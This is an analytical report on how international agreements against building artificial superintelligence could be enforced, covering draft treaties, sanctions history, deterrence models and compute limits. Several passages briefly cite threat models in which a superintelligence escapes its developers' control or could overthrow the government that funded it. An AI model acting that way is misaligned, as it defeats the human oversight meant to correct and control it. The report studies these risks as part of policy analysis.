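The longest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft's fifteen articles, which are meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. Late in 2025, Conjecture and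 ControlAI, two other organisations that campaign on these risks, proposed an agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot compete with the superpowers in AI.

| Draft | Who joins | What it forbids | Who finds a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Any state | Training above 10^24 operations | Members report suspects to the UN Security Council | No stated penalty |
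| Trager and colleagues | States that meet common standards | Weak oversight of civilian AI | An international AI organisation | Loss of certification and of trade |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then others | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards ASI | A council led by those two countries | Sanctions, then limited force |
| Conjecture and ControlAI | Middle powers, then others | Dangerous AI research beyond agreed red lines | The members together | Export controls, sanctions, embargo and, in extreme cases, force |

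Miotti left enforcement to an agency that the members would negotiate later. Until it existed, a suspected violation would go to the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia could each veto any response.

Trager and colleagues' proposal draws on civil aviation regulation and on the lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The organisation they propose would examine how a state regulates AI and certify the whole jurisdiction, not individual companies. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. Certification could require both restrictions, so a state that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certification.

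A government under this penalty knows which standards it must meet to have the penalty lifted. But more than a billion people now use AI, and an importer can hardly tell which shirts or car parts an uncertified model helped to design. Customs officers would have to ignore most such goods or stop nearly everything. A ban on AI services and chips would be much easier to apply. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a state could keep its certificate while its army trained a highly dangerous model.

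### From a complaint to an airstrike

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. This limit is low, since DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might have that many. The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers train dangerous models with less compute.

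Scher and colleagues set short deadlines in their draft agreement because AI develops quickly. An accused state has five days to explain itself, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Step | Terms | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A member raises a concern | The accused state acknowledges it within 36 hours and explains within 5 days | Any member |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 inspections a year in each country | The Executive Council, by consensus |
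| Finding of a violation | More monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, a call for sanctions | The Executive Council |
| Trade and asset restrictions, visa bans, appeal to the Security Council | Normally come before any use of force | Individual members |
| Cyberattack, seizure of chips, military strikes on AI facilities | Credible evidence of work towards ASI, and a public statement of aims | Individual members, with a review by the council |

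Article XII covers the last two rows. It permits the measures in the final row, called "Protective Actions", against both members and non-members. They must be necessary and proportionate, and a state may not use them to seize territory or change a government. The state must announce which activities it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, it acts by unanimous consensus, so it appears that either country could block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself. Nothing in Articles XI or XII works like the snapback clause that got around vetoes in the Iran agreement. China could act alone under Article XII if it had credible evidence of an American violation, but it could do that without an agreement.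 The formal procedure would therefore restrain smaller members far more than the two countries most able to build ASI.

MIRI recommends rewards for states that join and penalties for those that stay outside. Members would get access to the coalition's compute for useful applications, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and could not sell AI services to members. Members would also have to stop their own citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research abroad, so a researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue such research would risk arrest.

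MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with a state that seeks dangerous technology, but both are discouraging. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and nobody outside Iran can account for the country's enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences North Korea faced were not enough to stop it. The world has survived a few extra nuclear states, but MIRI believes that a single superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. If MIRI is right, sanctions as effective as those against North Korea would fail completely.

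The chip supply is a better argument for the plan. The United States and China together have most of the world's AI compute, and their allies and partners make the machines and memory that a newcomer would need. A state that defied both countries would be much more isolated than North Korea, which has always had at least one protector.

### Could middle powers withstand retaliation?

The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal assumes that neither superpower will cooperate at first. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to all non-members and limit imports of their AI services. If a non-member crossed the agreement's red lines, members would respond with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, they would treat AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

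All members would take each step together. This would make the penalties predictable, and a superpower that wanted to retaliate would have to spread its retaliation across the whole coalition. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions.

That is a low starting point. In the trade model used earlier for the Montreal Protocol, joining became worthwhile for a small country only when members held more than 60% of the market. At 20%, with the same made-up values, staying out costs 20 in lost trade with members, while joining costs 100, because a new member pays 20 to comply and gives up trade worth 80 with non-members. The first members would have to join out of fear of superintelligence, since the trade rules would discourage joining until the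 coalition was much larger.

Market share understates their leverage in one respect, because the Netherlands and South Korea control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. If both joined and cut off supplies, American developers would eventually run short of new chips, although their existing chips would keep working. But both countries also depend heavily on the United States. In the 1970s Washington made South Korea give up a reprocessing plant by threatening to withhold support for its reactors and its defence, and it could make similar threats again. The Netherlands relies on NATO, and its chip-equipment maker ASML needs American components. Leicht accepts that states in the chip supply chain have real leverage but thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

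He also objects that the plan offers middle powers no way to back out and rewards any that defect. Washington could break up the coalition one member at a time, offering one a trade deal and threatening another with tariffs, much as smugglers and third countries have weakened other sanctions for profit.

One of the proposal's authors has acknowledged that the first version did not deal with this, and has suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. He does not think the penalties would be enough, and relies more on members' conviction. He argues that a government would be hard to buy off if it believed the best outcome it could expect from the race was its country's absorption into an American-led order. That is probably true, but few governments seem to believe this, and a coalition of countries as different as India and France would need all of them to keep believing it through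 several elections.

Waiting would make enforcement harder. A superpower close to ASI would accept huge temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and according to the proposal itself, even complete isolation might then fail. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same group, adds that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if American or Chinese companies automate large parts of the economy. A superpower that needs fewer foreign workers and suppliers has less to fear from an embargo.

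### Punishing states that never signed

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a government that trained a large model without joining one of these agreements would not be violating it. Article XII of the MIRI draft would still apply to that government, just as it would to a member that cheated.

Refusing to trade is the easier penalty to defend. States are mostly free to choose their trading partners, and the treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer already restrict trade with countries that haven't joined them. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination between members but allow exceptions for essential security interests. A complete embargo is harder to justify than a chip ban because it would hurt people with no connection to AI.

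Force is much harder to justify. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is very different from an invasion. Scher and colleagues answer that ASI anywhere would threaten every state and could arrive too fast for anyone to wait. However, the Charter takes priority over other treaties, so a group of states can't authorise itself to bomb a state outside the group by signing a new one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

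The moral argument for penalties depends on how likely the danger is. If a foreign laboratory had a 10% chance of killing everyone, its government could hardly call the matter an internal affair. Yet experts disagree widely about the odds, and the states threatening punishment would also be the ones judging the evidence.

Outsiders would also object that joining the agreement in the MIRI draft would give them little say. Amendments take effect when the council agrees, without a vote of the other members, and the technical staff must pass everything they learn to Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of who has power over AI, and expect the council to admit other important states. A small council can decide faster, but a country that faces penalties for staying out and has no vote after joining has good reason to call the arrangement a cartel. Governments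 that see it that way will be slow to enforce its sanctions.

### Does a threat of force deter or provoke?

Most arms control treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues make it explicit because they think a clear threat deters better, and because writing it down lets them limit its use. They treat strikes as a last resort, mainly against governments that mistakenly see a recklessly built ASI as an advantage.

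Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews the arguments for a related idea, that great powers will sabotage one another's AI projects without any treaty. He takes the case of China trying to stop the United States and breaks it into three conditions. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had ASI. Given that, he sees a 60% chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together these come to

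0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are one researcher's judgements, but his reasons for doubt are useful for testing Article XII. A state may not know which step in AI development would justify an attack, since progress is gradual and a rival can advance in small stages. It may fear nuclear escalation, and its rival may not believe its threats. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

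Article XII would make the red line clearer, because 10^24 operations is a definite number. It might also lower the risk of escalation between members, who would have promised not to retaliate, but a member under attack might break that promise, and non-members would not be bound by it. No clause can make it safe to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, so the threat is most believable against weak states, which are the least likely to build ASI.

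The threat of attack could also provoke what it aims to prevent, since a threatened country might, as Delaney points out, move its AI development into hardened underground sites or spread training over many places. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but those strikes also led Iran to end ordinary inspections at its enrichment plants. Under Article XII, an attack stops once the coalition has verified that the threat is over, but the attack may well drive out the people who could verify this.

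The limits on misuse are also weaker than they look. A state can act on its own reading of the evidence and face review only afterward. If the United States or China carried out a strike, that country would sit on the council reviewing it and could block any criticism, because the council decides by consensus.

### The case that enforcement would hardly matter

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the drafters worry too much about force. They argue that a race to ASI is so dangerous for everyone in it that governments would want to stop if they understood the danger. Rivals might go to war to prevent one another from winning, the winner might lose control of its system, and whoever controlled a working ASI could overthrow the government that paid for it. The prospect of such a conflict may therefore be enough to enforce an agreement.

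They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They assign each side a payoff of 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Their figures imply how much trust a state needs. Let h be the chance that the rival holds back, and w the value of racing alone. Holding back brings 10 × h on average, and racing brings w × h + 1 × (1 − h). Holding back is better if

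h > 1 / (11 − w)

| Value of racing alone | Trust needed before a state holds back |
|---|---|
| 2, as in the paper | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | No amount is enough |

If w is 2, the paper's value, even poor verification would be enough. But governments disagree about w. A leader who believes that engineers can control ASI, and that it would bring lasting military dominance, might put w at 12 and race however trustworthy the rival was. A penalty of 4 for racing alone would cut w to 8, and the same leader would then hold back if the rival seemed more than 33% likely to hold back too.

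Katzke and Futerman also give an example of a government that does understand the danger and races anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. Better verification or a credible penalty on China could change its mind by reducing the chance that China builds ASI to below 10%.

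Their argument works best for two well-informed superpowers. It is less reassuring about other states, because one state that goes ahead is enough to restart the race. If ten states could build ASI and each had an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would is only about 60%. With a shared understanding, members would need penalties less often, but they would still need some for any government that did not share it.

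### Leaving an agreement

Members can also escape penalties by withdrawing. Under the MIRI draft, a state must give twelve months' notice and spend that time handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and its most advanced chipmaking equipment. Article XII still applies after it leaves. Scher and colleagues want exit to be hard because one departure could set off a race.

Finke worries about the opposite problem, that members will still be bound by the agreement while an outsider catches up. He assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries, and recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond before a newcomer was ready. Only about 28% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites have notice periods of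 four months or less.

Finke would also end the agreement after five years unless members agreed on conditions for relaxing it or extended it by two years. By then, a new organisation would have worked out what evidence of safety should be enough. The deadline would make it easier for wary governments to sign, but he warns that developers who expected the limits to lapse could use the time to prepare. A sanctioned outsider could also wait for the agreement to end, as Iran waited for a change of American president.

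Neither text can do much to bind a superpower. Finke assumes that material penalties on the great powers would be minor, and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause on extraordinary events. It is hard to imagine who would make it dismantle most of the world's AI compute if it left the MIRI agreement. For small states, the MIRI terms would make joining close to irreversible, which is a reason to hesitate before signing.

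### Penalties that arrive too late

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. Barnett thinks leaders might be unwilling to threaten force, which would leave deterrence too weak. That could cause limits on research to fail and make states more reluctant to accept inspections. He replies that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own developers would probably be frightened enough to act against others. This seems too optimistic. Stopping a company at home costs money, but attacking another country can get people killed, and many governments that gave up nuclear weapons themselves have refused to fight anyone over them.

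Barnett regards weak enforcement as reversible, since governments can change their minds. The spread of chips and improvements in methods are much harder to undo. Smuggling and ordinary sales are taking chips to more places, and some states may stockpile them because they expect a ban. Better methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability each year, by a factor estimated at between 3 and 60. Even at the lowest rate, work that takes 9 × 10^24 operations today would take 10^24 in two years, so the MIRI limit would have to keep falling.

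Training a dangerous model is the hardest change to reverse. A developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train one but only a few to run it, and the largest open-weight models fit into about a terabyte of storage. Barnett concludes that no one can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A state that gave in after training such a model could surrender its chips but couldn't prove that it had given up the model. Other governments would then have little reason to lift their sanctions, so the state could expect to gain little by giving in.

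## Why some cases succeeded and others failed

The table below compares the main cases. "Suppliers" are the states or firms that could have given the target what the senders withheld. Several entries are judgements on which readers of the same history might disagree.

| Case | Demand | Target's dependence | Suppliers taking part | Breach visible? | Relief believable? | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
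| South Korea, 1975–76 | Cancel a reprocessing plant | Very high | All that mattered | Yes | Yes | Under a year | Complied |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | End reprocessing and enrichment | Very high | United States | Only with inspectors or an informer | Partly | Months, twice | Complied, restarted, complied again |
| Pakistan, 1977–98 | Stop the weapons programme | High, but sanctions waived | United States, France | Partly | Aid came anyway | 21 years | Built the bomb |
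| Japan (Toshiba Machine), 1986–87 | Enforce export controls | High | United States | Late | Partly | Under 2 years | Passed a new law |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Give up banned weapons | High | Nearly all states | Until inspectors left in 1998 | No | 12 years | Disarmed, then invaded |
| Libya, 2003 | Give up weapons programmes | Moderate | United States | After a cargo seizure | Yes | 9 months, after 17 years of sanctions | Complied |
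| Iran, 2012–15 | Limit enrichment | High | United States, EU, most oil buyers | Mostly | Fairly | 3 years | Agreed limits |
| Iran, since 2018 | End enrichment | High | United States, others under pressure | Less and less | No | 8 years | No lasting agreement |
| North Korea, since 2006 | Give up nuclear weapons | High, on China | Nearly all, on paper | Partly | No | 20 years | Kept building |
| Spyware sellers, since 2021 | Stop supplying abusers | Moderate | United States, partly Israel | Rarely | Unclear | 5 years | Weaker, still selling |
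| Montreal Protocol outsiders, from 1990 | Join or follow the rules | High for exporters | Most of the market | Yes | Yes | About 20 years | All joined |
| FATF grey list | Carry out a written plan | High | Main financial centres | Yes | Yes | Often years | Most reformed |
| Chinese AI developers, since 2022 | None (denial of chips) | High for chips | United States and allies, unevenly | Often not | None on offer | 4 years | Less compute, small lag |
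| Anthropic, June 2026 | Withdraw two models | Total | United States | Yes | Unclear beforehand | Immediate | Complied |

### Dependence, size and alliances

Nearly every target that gave in depended heavily on whoever was pressuring it. But Pakistan and post-2018 Iran also had a great deal to lose, and neither gave in. Dependence gives others a way to hurt the target, but it doesn't assure the target that complying will end the pressure.

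Statistical studies also find that sanctions that cost the target more do not reliably succeed more often. Felbermayr and colleagues call this a puzzle. They suggest that the stakes differ between cases and that estimates of the cost may be too high because they ignore the target's new trade with other countries.

A country can be open to trade without depending on the sender. A study by José Caetano and colleagues found that greater trade openness made senders more likely to give up. An open economy has many partners and can replace one of them, whereas South Korea in 1975 relied on a single protector.

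The effect of relative size is harder to interpret. Since the 1990s, countries have been more likely to impose sanctions on much smaller countries, but before the 1970s they were slightly less likely to. Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that small countries used to give in when a large one threatened them, so that only disputes between countries closer in size led to sanctions.

*When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (CNAS, 2019), Dursun Peksen's summary of the research, also reports that democracies yield more often than autocracies, and allies more often than rivals. The nuclear cases support only the point about allies. South Korea, Taiwan, Libya and Iraq were all autocracies when they gave up their programmes, but South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection, gave in within months. An autocrat can shift economic losses onto the public, but can't offset the loss of an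 ally's military protection that way.

### Who joins in

Sanctions have a lower success rate when the target gets outside help. Whether other states could replace the lost trade, and chose to, mostly explains two cases that seem to contradict the finding that joint sanctions work better. The United States got Japan to change course practically alone, while sanctions on North Korea have had little result, although nearly every government in the world is formally bound to impose them. France and Canada chose not to supply South Korea, though they could have, while China often supplied North Korea.

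One large sender can also force other countries to take part. Research on the American embargo of Cuba, which Felbermayr and colleagues review, found that pressure on third countries cost Cuba significantly more than the loss of direct trade with the United States. American secondary sanctions had a similar effect on Iran after 2018, yet no agreement followed, so wide participation isn't enough for success either.

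### The size of the demand and the promise of relief

Iran's two rows are the closest to an experiment here, because under comparable economic pressure Iran accepted limits on enrichment but refused to end it. This fits Peksen's finding that modest demands succeed more often. But his examples of modest demands are freeing a political prisoner and settling a minor trade dispute, so by that standard the demands in all the nuclear cases were difficult. Libya accepted a sweeping demand, but its programme was only half assembled and so was easier to give up.

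Believable relief separates the successes from the failures better than anything else in the table. Targets that could expect compliance to end the pressure mostly complied. Iraq is the main exception, since it disarmed although the United States would not reward partial compliance. Neither Peksen nor Felbermayr and colleagues list relief among the predictors of success, perhaps because a government's expectations are hard to measure. The same difficulty is a reason to distrust the table, since it is tempting to call relief believable just because the target complied.

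### Speed, scope and threats

Peksen recommends sanctions that do major damage immediately, before the target can adapt. North Korea had ten years to adapt before the UN restricted its main exports. In Iran, trade sanctions led some agricultural sectors to increase production by up to 30%, according to research cited by Felbermayr and colleagues. The Security Council acted quickly in August 1990, banning nearly all trade with Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait, but Iraq stayed in Kuwait until an army drove it out. FATF's procedure is slower, which suits its demands because countries need time to pass laws and train supervisors.

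Researchers disagree about whether broad or narrow sanctions work better. Felbermayr and colleagues cite one study in which complete trade bans worked better than partial ones, and another in which "smart" sanctions, aimed at particular people or sectors, usually worked better than broad ones. Peksen puts the success rate of conventional trade and financial sanctions at about 40% and that of most targeted ones at about 20%. The spyware cases fit the lower figure. Governments may also choose narrow sanctions when they care less about the result, which would lower the success rate regardless of how good the design is.

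The cases match the statistics most clearly on threats. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan all made their main concessions before the heaviest penalty took effect. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, threats work better when the demand is precise, the expected cost is high and people inside the target country can influence policy. Japan met all three conditions once one of its largest electronics companies stood to lose the American market. The American threats over distillation in 2026 were much less precise, since officials took months to say publicly which kinds of distillation they objected to.

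### What fourteen cases cannot show

The table has six factors besides the outcome. Even if each had only two possible values, they could combine in 2^6 = 64 ways, and fourteen cases can cover at most fourteen of these. Many different explanations will therefore fit the outcomes. The cases also differ in scale, since one covers a single company for nineteen days and another covers more than a hundred countries. The United States took part in all of them, so we can learn little from them about what other senders could achieve.

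Well-known cases can mislead badly because, as Felbermayr and colleagues point out, cases such as Cuba became famous and lasted so long precisely because the sanctions had failed. Political scientists once concluded from such cases that sanctions don't work. The table also leaves out governments that never started a programme because a threat deterred them.

Governments also choose which countries to punish. In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, Kaplow scored countries by which nuclear agreements they had joined. Among countries that sought nuclear weapons, those with more commitments were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear sites. Kaplow argues that other governments see these countries as less dangerous and expect them to respond to milder pressure. If so, sanctions fall disproportionately on the governments least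 likely to yield, which lowers their measured success rate.

### Iraq in the 1990s

Iraq faced the most complete sanctions of any case in the table. After the 1991 war the Security Council kept the embargo in place until Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. For the first six years Iraq could sell no oil except a small amount to Jordan.

Lopez and Cortright (2004) argue that the sanctions on Iraq worked. Iraq's military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to under $1.4 billion a year through the 1990s, according to American government estimates. By 1998 Iraq had imported $47 billion less in arms than it would have at its 1980s pace. A multinational naval force searched more than 12,000 ships in ten years, and in 1995 the CIA intercepted 115 missile gyroscopes in Jordan. Iraq made perhaps $2 billion a year from smuggling and kickbacks,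 but most of that went to the army, the security services, palaces and bribes.

Sanctions also gave inspectors leverage. Iraq accepted permanent monitoring in November 1993 in the hope of relief, and inspectors then destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons. Some of the fall in military spending would have happened anyway, since Iraq's war with Iran had ended in 1988 and the 1991 war had wrecked much of its army. The case that sanctions constrained Iraq is still very strong. Sanctions were less successful at coercing Iraq, partly because the United States and Britain blocked even a statement acknowledging its cooperation.

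The countries that imposed sanctions on Iraq did not realise they had succeeded. After inspectors left in December 1998, American officials relied on defectors' stories and worst-case assumptions. Inspectors returned in late 2002, made 237 visits to 148 sites and found no revived weapons programmes, but the United States still invaded in March 2003. Hans Blix, who led those inspections, later wrote that the world had disarmed Iraq "without knowing it".

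### How many Iraqi children died

Iraq imported about 70% of its food, and bombing had wrecked its power stations and water systems. Income per head fell from around $3,500 to under $700, according to MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000). The UN proposed in 1991 that Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine, but the Iraqi government refused such a scheme until 1996, and the first supplies arrived in 1997. Nobody seriously disputes that Iraqis suffered, but there is disagreement about how many children died.

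| Estimate | Finding | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Survey in Baghdad, 1995 | 567,000 child deaths | Repeat interviews failed to confirm many of the deaths |
| Richard Garfield of Columbia University | 227,000 extra deaths of under-fives from 1990 to March 1998; later, 350,000 through 2000 | The higher figure used the Unicef survey below |
| Unicef survey, 1999 | Deaths of under-fives in central and southern Iraq rose from 56 to 131 per 1,000 births | Three later surveys found no such rise |
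| Surveys of 2004, 2006 and 2011 | About 40 per 1,000 in the late 1990s | The UN lowered its own estimates in 2009 |

The Nation's *A Hard Look at Iraq Sanctions* gives Garfield's figures and notes that he attributed some of the deaths to the 1991 bombing. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) concludes that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the Unicef survey to get the sanctions lifted. The government had provided the survey's field staff in the area it controlled. Supporters of the 2003 invasion also used the numbers. In 2010 Tony Blair compared a death rate of 130 under Saddam with 40 afterwards to show a benefit of removing him.

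The Geneva International Centre for Justice's *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime* defends the survey, pointing out that Unicef controlled the method and that an independent panel found no problems. But the panel did its review before the three later surveys, so it could not compare the results, and the centre does not explain why all three disagree with the survey it defends.

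Dyson and Cetorelli have the better case, though the later surveys have weaknesses. Mothers tend to forget or leave out deaths from long ago, and the organisers of the 2004 survey were so worried about undercounting deaths that they interviewed every household again. Sanctions may therefore have killed many children without doubling their death rate. Iraq's food rationing probably prevented a much worse outcome.

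MERIP finds that embargoes do the most damage to health when they are multilateral, comprehensive and quick, and when they target countries that rely on imports. Peksen recommends some of these same conditions for making sanctions work, so making sanctions effective can conflict with protecting civilians. A successful threat avoids this conflict, and a ban on goods that civilians don't need to stay alive, such as centrifuges or AI chips, largely avoids it.

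### The 2025 estimate of deaths worldwide

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025) estimates that unilateral sanctions by the United States or the European Union caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95% confidence interval about 368,000 to 761,000). For comparison, it puts battle deaths at about 106,000 a year.

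They studied 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 and asked whether death rates rose when a country came under sanctions, after allowing for income, war, democracy and other differences. They gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. They also checked the timing, and found no significant rise before sanctions began and a growing one afterwards. Sanctions of any kind raised the death rate of children under five by 8.4 log points, or about 9%. To turn such an effect into deaths, take a sanctioned country where 100,000 young children die in a year. The number attributed to sanctions is

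100,000 × (1 − e^(−0.084)) ≈ 8,100

Sanctioned countries are often already in crisis, so the researchers also needed a factor that makes sanctions more likely without directly harming health. They used how far a country's UN voting record differed from that of the United States or Europe. For unilateral sanctions, the kind behind the headline figure, this test confirmed the effect only for newborns and infants. Governments that vote against the United States may also run their economies badly, which could distort the test, but most results held after controlling for economic policy.

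The larger weakness is that the method records only whether a country is under sanctions, not how severe they are. The estimated deaths are 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, which implies that almost 16 million people die there each year, more than a quarter of the world's deaths. Applying an average effect to so many people can produce a very large estimate even where the sanctions are light. But controlling for income may hide some of the harm, since sanctions kill partly by making people poorer.

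Life expectancy in Iran shows no break that matches the changes in sanctions, even though Iran should be a clear example of the harm they cause. Majdzadeh (2026), who points this out in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, thinks the harm may appear first in medicine shortages, higher costs and interrupted treatment. By contrast, Al Jazeera's *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war* says that the sanctions before 2015 shattered Iran's health system.

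Economists have long disagreed about how much harm American sanctions did in Venezuela. Mark Weisbrot, one of the *Lancet* study's three contributors, had earlier linked the sanctions to more than 40,000 deaths there in 2017 and 2018. Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* disputed that work because living standards had been collapsing before the sanctions. When other economists made a similar argument about Venezuela's income in 2026, *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse* (Rodríguez, 2026) replied that they had ignored the effect of oil prices. Rodríguez has been an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank critical of American sanctions, funded the research for the *Lancet* study.

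The exact total is very uncertain, but even a quarter of it would exceed the number of battle deaths. The study found no significant effect for UN sanctions. Rodríguez and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that UN sanctions are safer, because their data are also compatible with substantial harm. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a 2023 review, reports that other cross-country research found sizeable losses of life expectancy under both UN and American sanctions.

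### What international law allows

The Security Council has the clearest authority to impose sanctions. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can order all UN members to act once it finds a threat to peace. Commonweal's *Sanctioning Death in Iraq* explains that such an order overrides a state's other treaty duties and that no court can hear an appeal against the Council. National and regional courts can still interfere with how its orders are carried out. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the European measure that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN's al-Qaida list, because he had no fair chance to answer the case against him. The Council set up an ombudsperson for that list the next year.

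Without the Council, a state injured by another's breach of international law can take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation owed to the offender. Under articles drawn up by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, the injured state must first call on the offender to comply. Its response must be proportionate, respect basic human rights and end when the offender complies. Lawyers disagree about whether states that have not suffered directly may do the same, for instance by freezing the Russian central bank's reserves over the invasion of Ukraine.

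A country acting alone can usually sanction another that has broken no international rule, as long as it only withholds something it never owed. India broke no treaty when it tested nuclear weapons, but the United States could still cut off aid to it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervention, although it did breach a friendship treaty between the two countries. In 2018 the court relied on a similar treaty with Iran to order the United States to let through food, medicine and parts for aircraft safety, and the United States responded by leaving the treaty.

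Secondary sanctions are harder to defend because they restrict what foreigners do outside the sanctioning country's territory. Since 1996 the EU has forbidden its companies to obey some American sanctions on Cuba, and since 2018 some of those on Iran, though most large companies feared the United States more than the EU. Sabatini and Isard consider it unclear where unilateral sanctions in general fit into international law.

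Many governments reject unilateral sanctions outright. The UN General Assembly has condemned the American embargo on Cuba almost every year since 1992, including by 165 votes to 7 in October 2025. In 2014 the Human Rights Council criticised the "disproportionate and indiscriminate human costs" of unilateral sanctions. Developing countries also object that only large economies can use them effectively, and that the country imposing them acts as both accuser and judge.

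Some critics of sanctions also impose them. Felbermayr and colleagues found that in 2023 Russia had sanctions on 53 countries and China on 47, not counting China's informal boycotts. But a government that considers a sanction illegitimate is unlikely to make its own banks and ports enforce it, so these objections weaken sanctions even when they are lawful.

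## What sanctions on AI development would need

To stop a forbidden AI project, governments would need a clear rule, a way to catch anyone who breaks it, and control over something the developer still needs. They would also have to act before the developer finished. As of the end of 2026, a few governments can deny new chips to most buyers, but the other requirements are met only in part or not at all.

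### A clear rule

A limit on training compute applies before a model exists. An inspector with the training records can count the arithmetic operations and determine whether the developer exceeded the limit. Deciding where to set the limit is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them set a limit that nobody may exceed, one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

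The highest proposed limits on training compute now look too loose. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A ceiling of 10^27 would have allowed all of those models, although both proposals with that ceiling also require a licence above 10^25. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

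Any fixed limit has to keep falling as methods improve. RAND estimated a gain in efficiency of roughly threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold. Suppose governments set the limit at a tenth of what a dangerous model needs today. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, that margin lasts

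ln 10 / ln g years

or about 25 months at threefold and 15 months at sixfold. Treaties take much longer to negotiate. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, notes that governments needed more than ten years to get from the first UN discussions of nuclear supervision to the IAEA's statute.

A fixed limit also covers a growing number of ordinary models as developers buy more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Inspectors would spend much of their time on models that raise no concerns.

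Capability tests measure what governments fear, such as a model's skill at breaking into networks. But nobody can test a model until the developer has trained it, and the result depends on how the tester runs the test. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that letting a model use more compute during a test changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A developer accused because of a test that allowed a lot of compute could respond with one that allowed less.

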